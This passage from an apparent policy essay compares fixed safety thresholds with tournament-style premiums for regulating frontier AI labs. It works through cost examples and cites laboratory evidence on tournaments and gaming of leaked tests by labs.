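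For AI, the common shock could be a new training method that makes every lab's models harder to control. Suppose an extra point of safety costs $50 million in an easy year and $200 million in a hard one, and the regulator offers $1.2 billion to any lab that beats the threshold by 10 points. In an easy year, those 10 points cost a lab $0.5 billion, so every lab adds exactly 10. In a hard year, they cost $2 billion, so no lab tries.

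If the regulator instead gives $1.2 billion to the safer model in each pair, equal labs each spend an average of $0.6 billion extra in both years. That raises safety by 12 points in an easy year and three in a hard one. The regulator doesn't have to know which kind of year it is, because the average bid depends on the premium and the labs work out how much safety that money will buy.

Ranking labs against each other can protect against some kinds of gaming. If a leaked test lets every lab add 10 points to its score, a fixed standard becomes much easier to meet, while the ranking stays the same. But labs may not gain equally from the leak. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, weaker contestants rely more on routine work, so gaming could narrow the measured gap between a careful lab and a careless one. A ranking also can't show that the whole group is unsafe.

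Laboratory evidence is less favourable to tournaments than the theory is. Wu and Roe (2003) found that people tended to work harder under fixed standards than in tournaments. Effort in tournaments also appeared to fall as the common shock became more variable, which is when tournaments should be most useful. The people who set the contracts did better with fixed standards when common shocks were small or moderate.

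Frontier AI labs probably face large common shocks, since they use similar methods and nobody knows how those methods will behave in more capable models. That is a reason to use a relative premium, but only on top of a threshold strict enough to keep the least safe models off the market. The regulator could then raise the threshold as it learned from the comparisons what labs could achieve. Labs that expected this would have a reason to hold back, because a good score this year would make next year's standard harder to meet.
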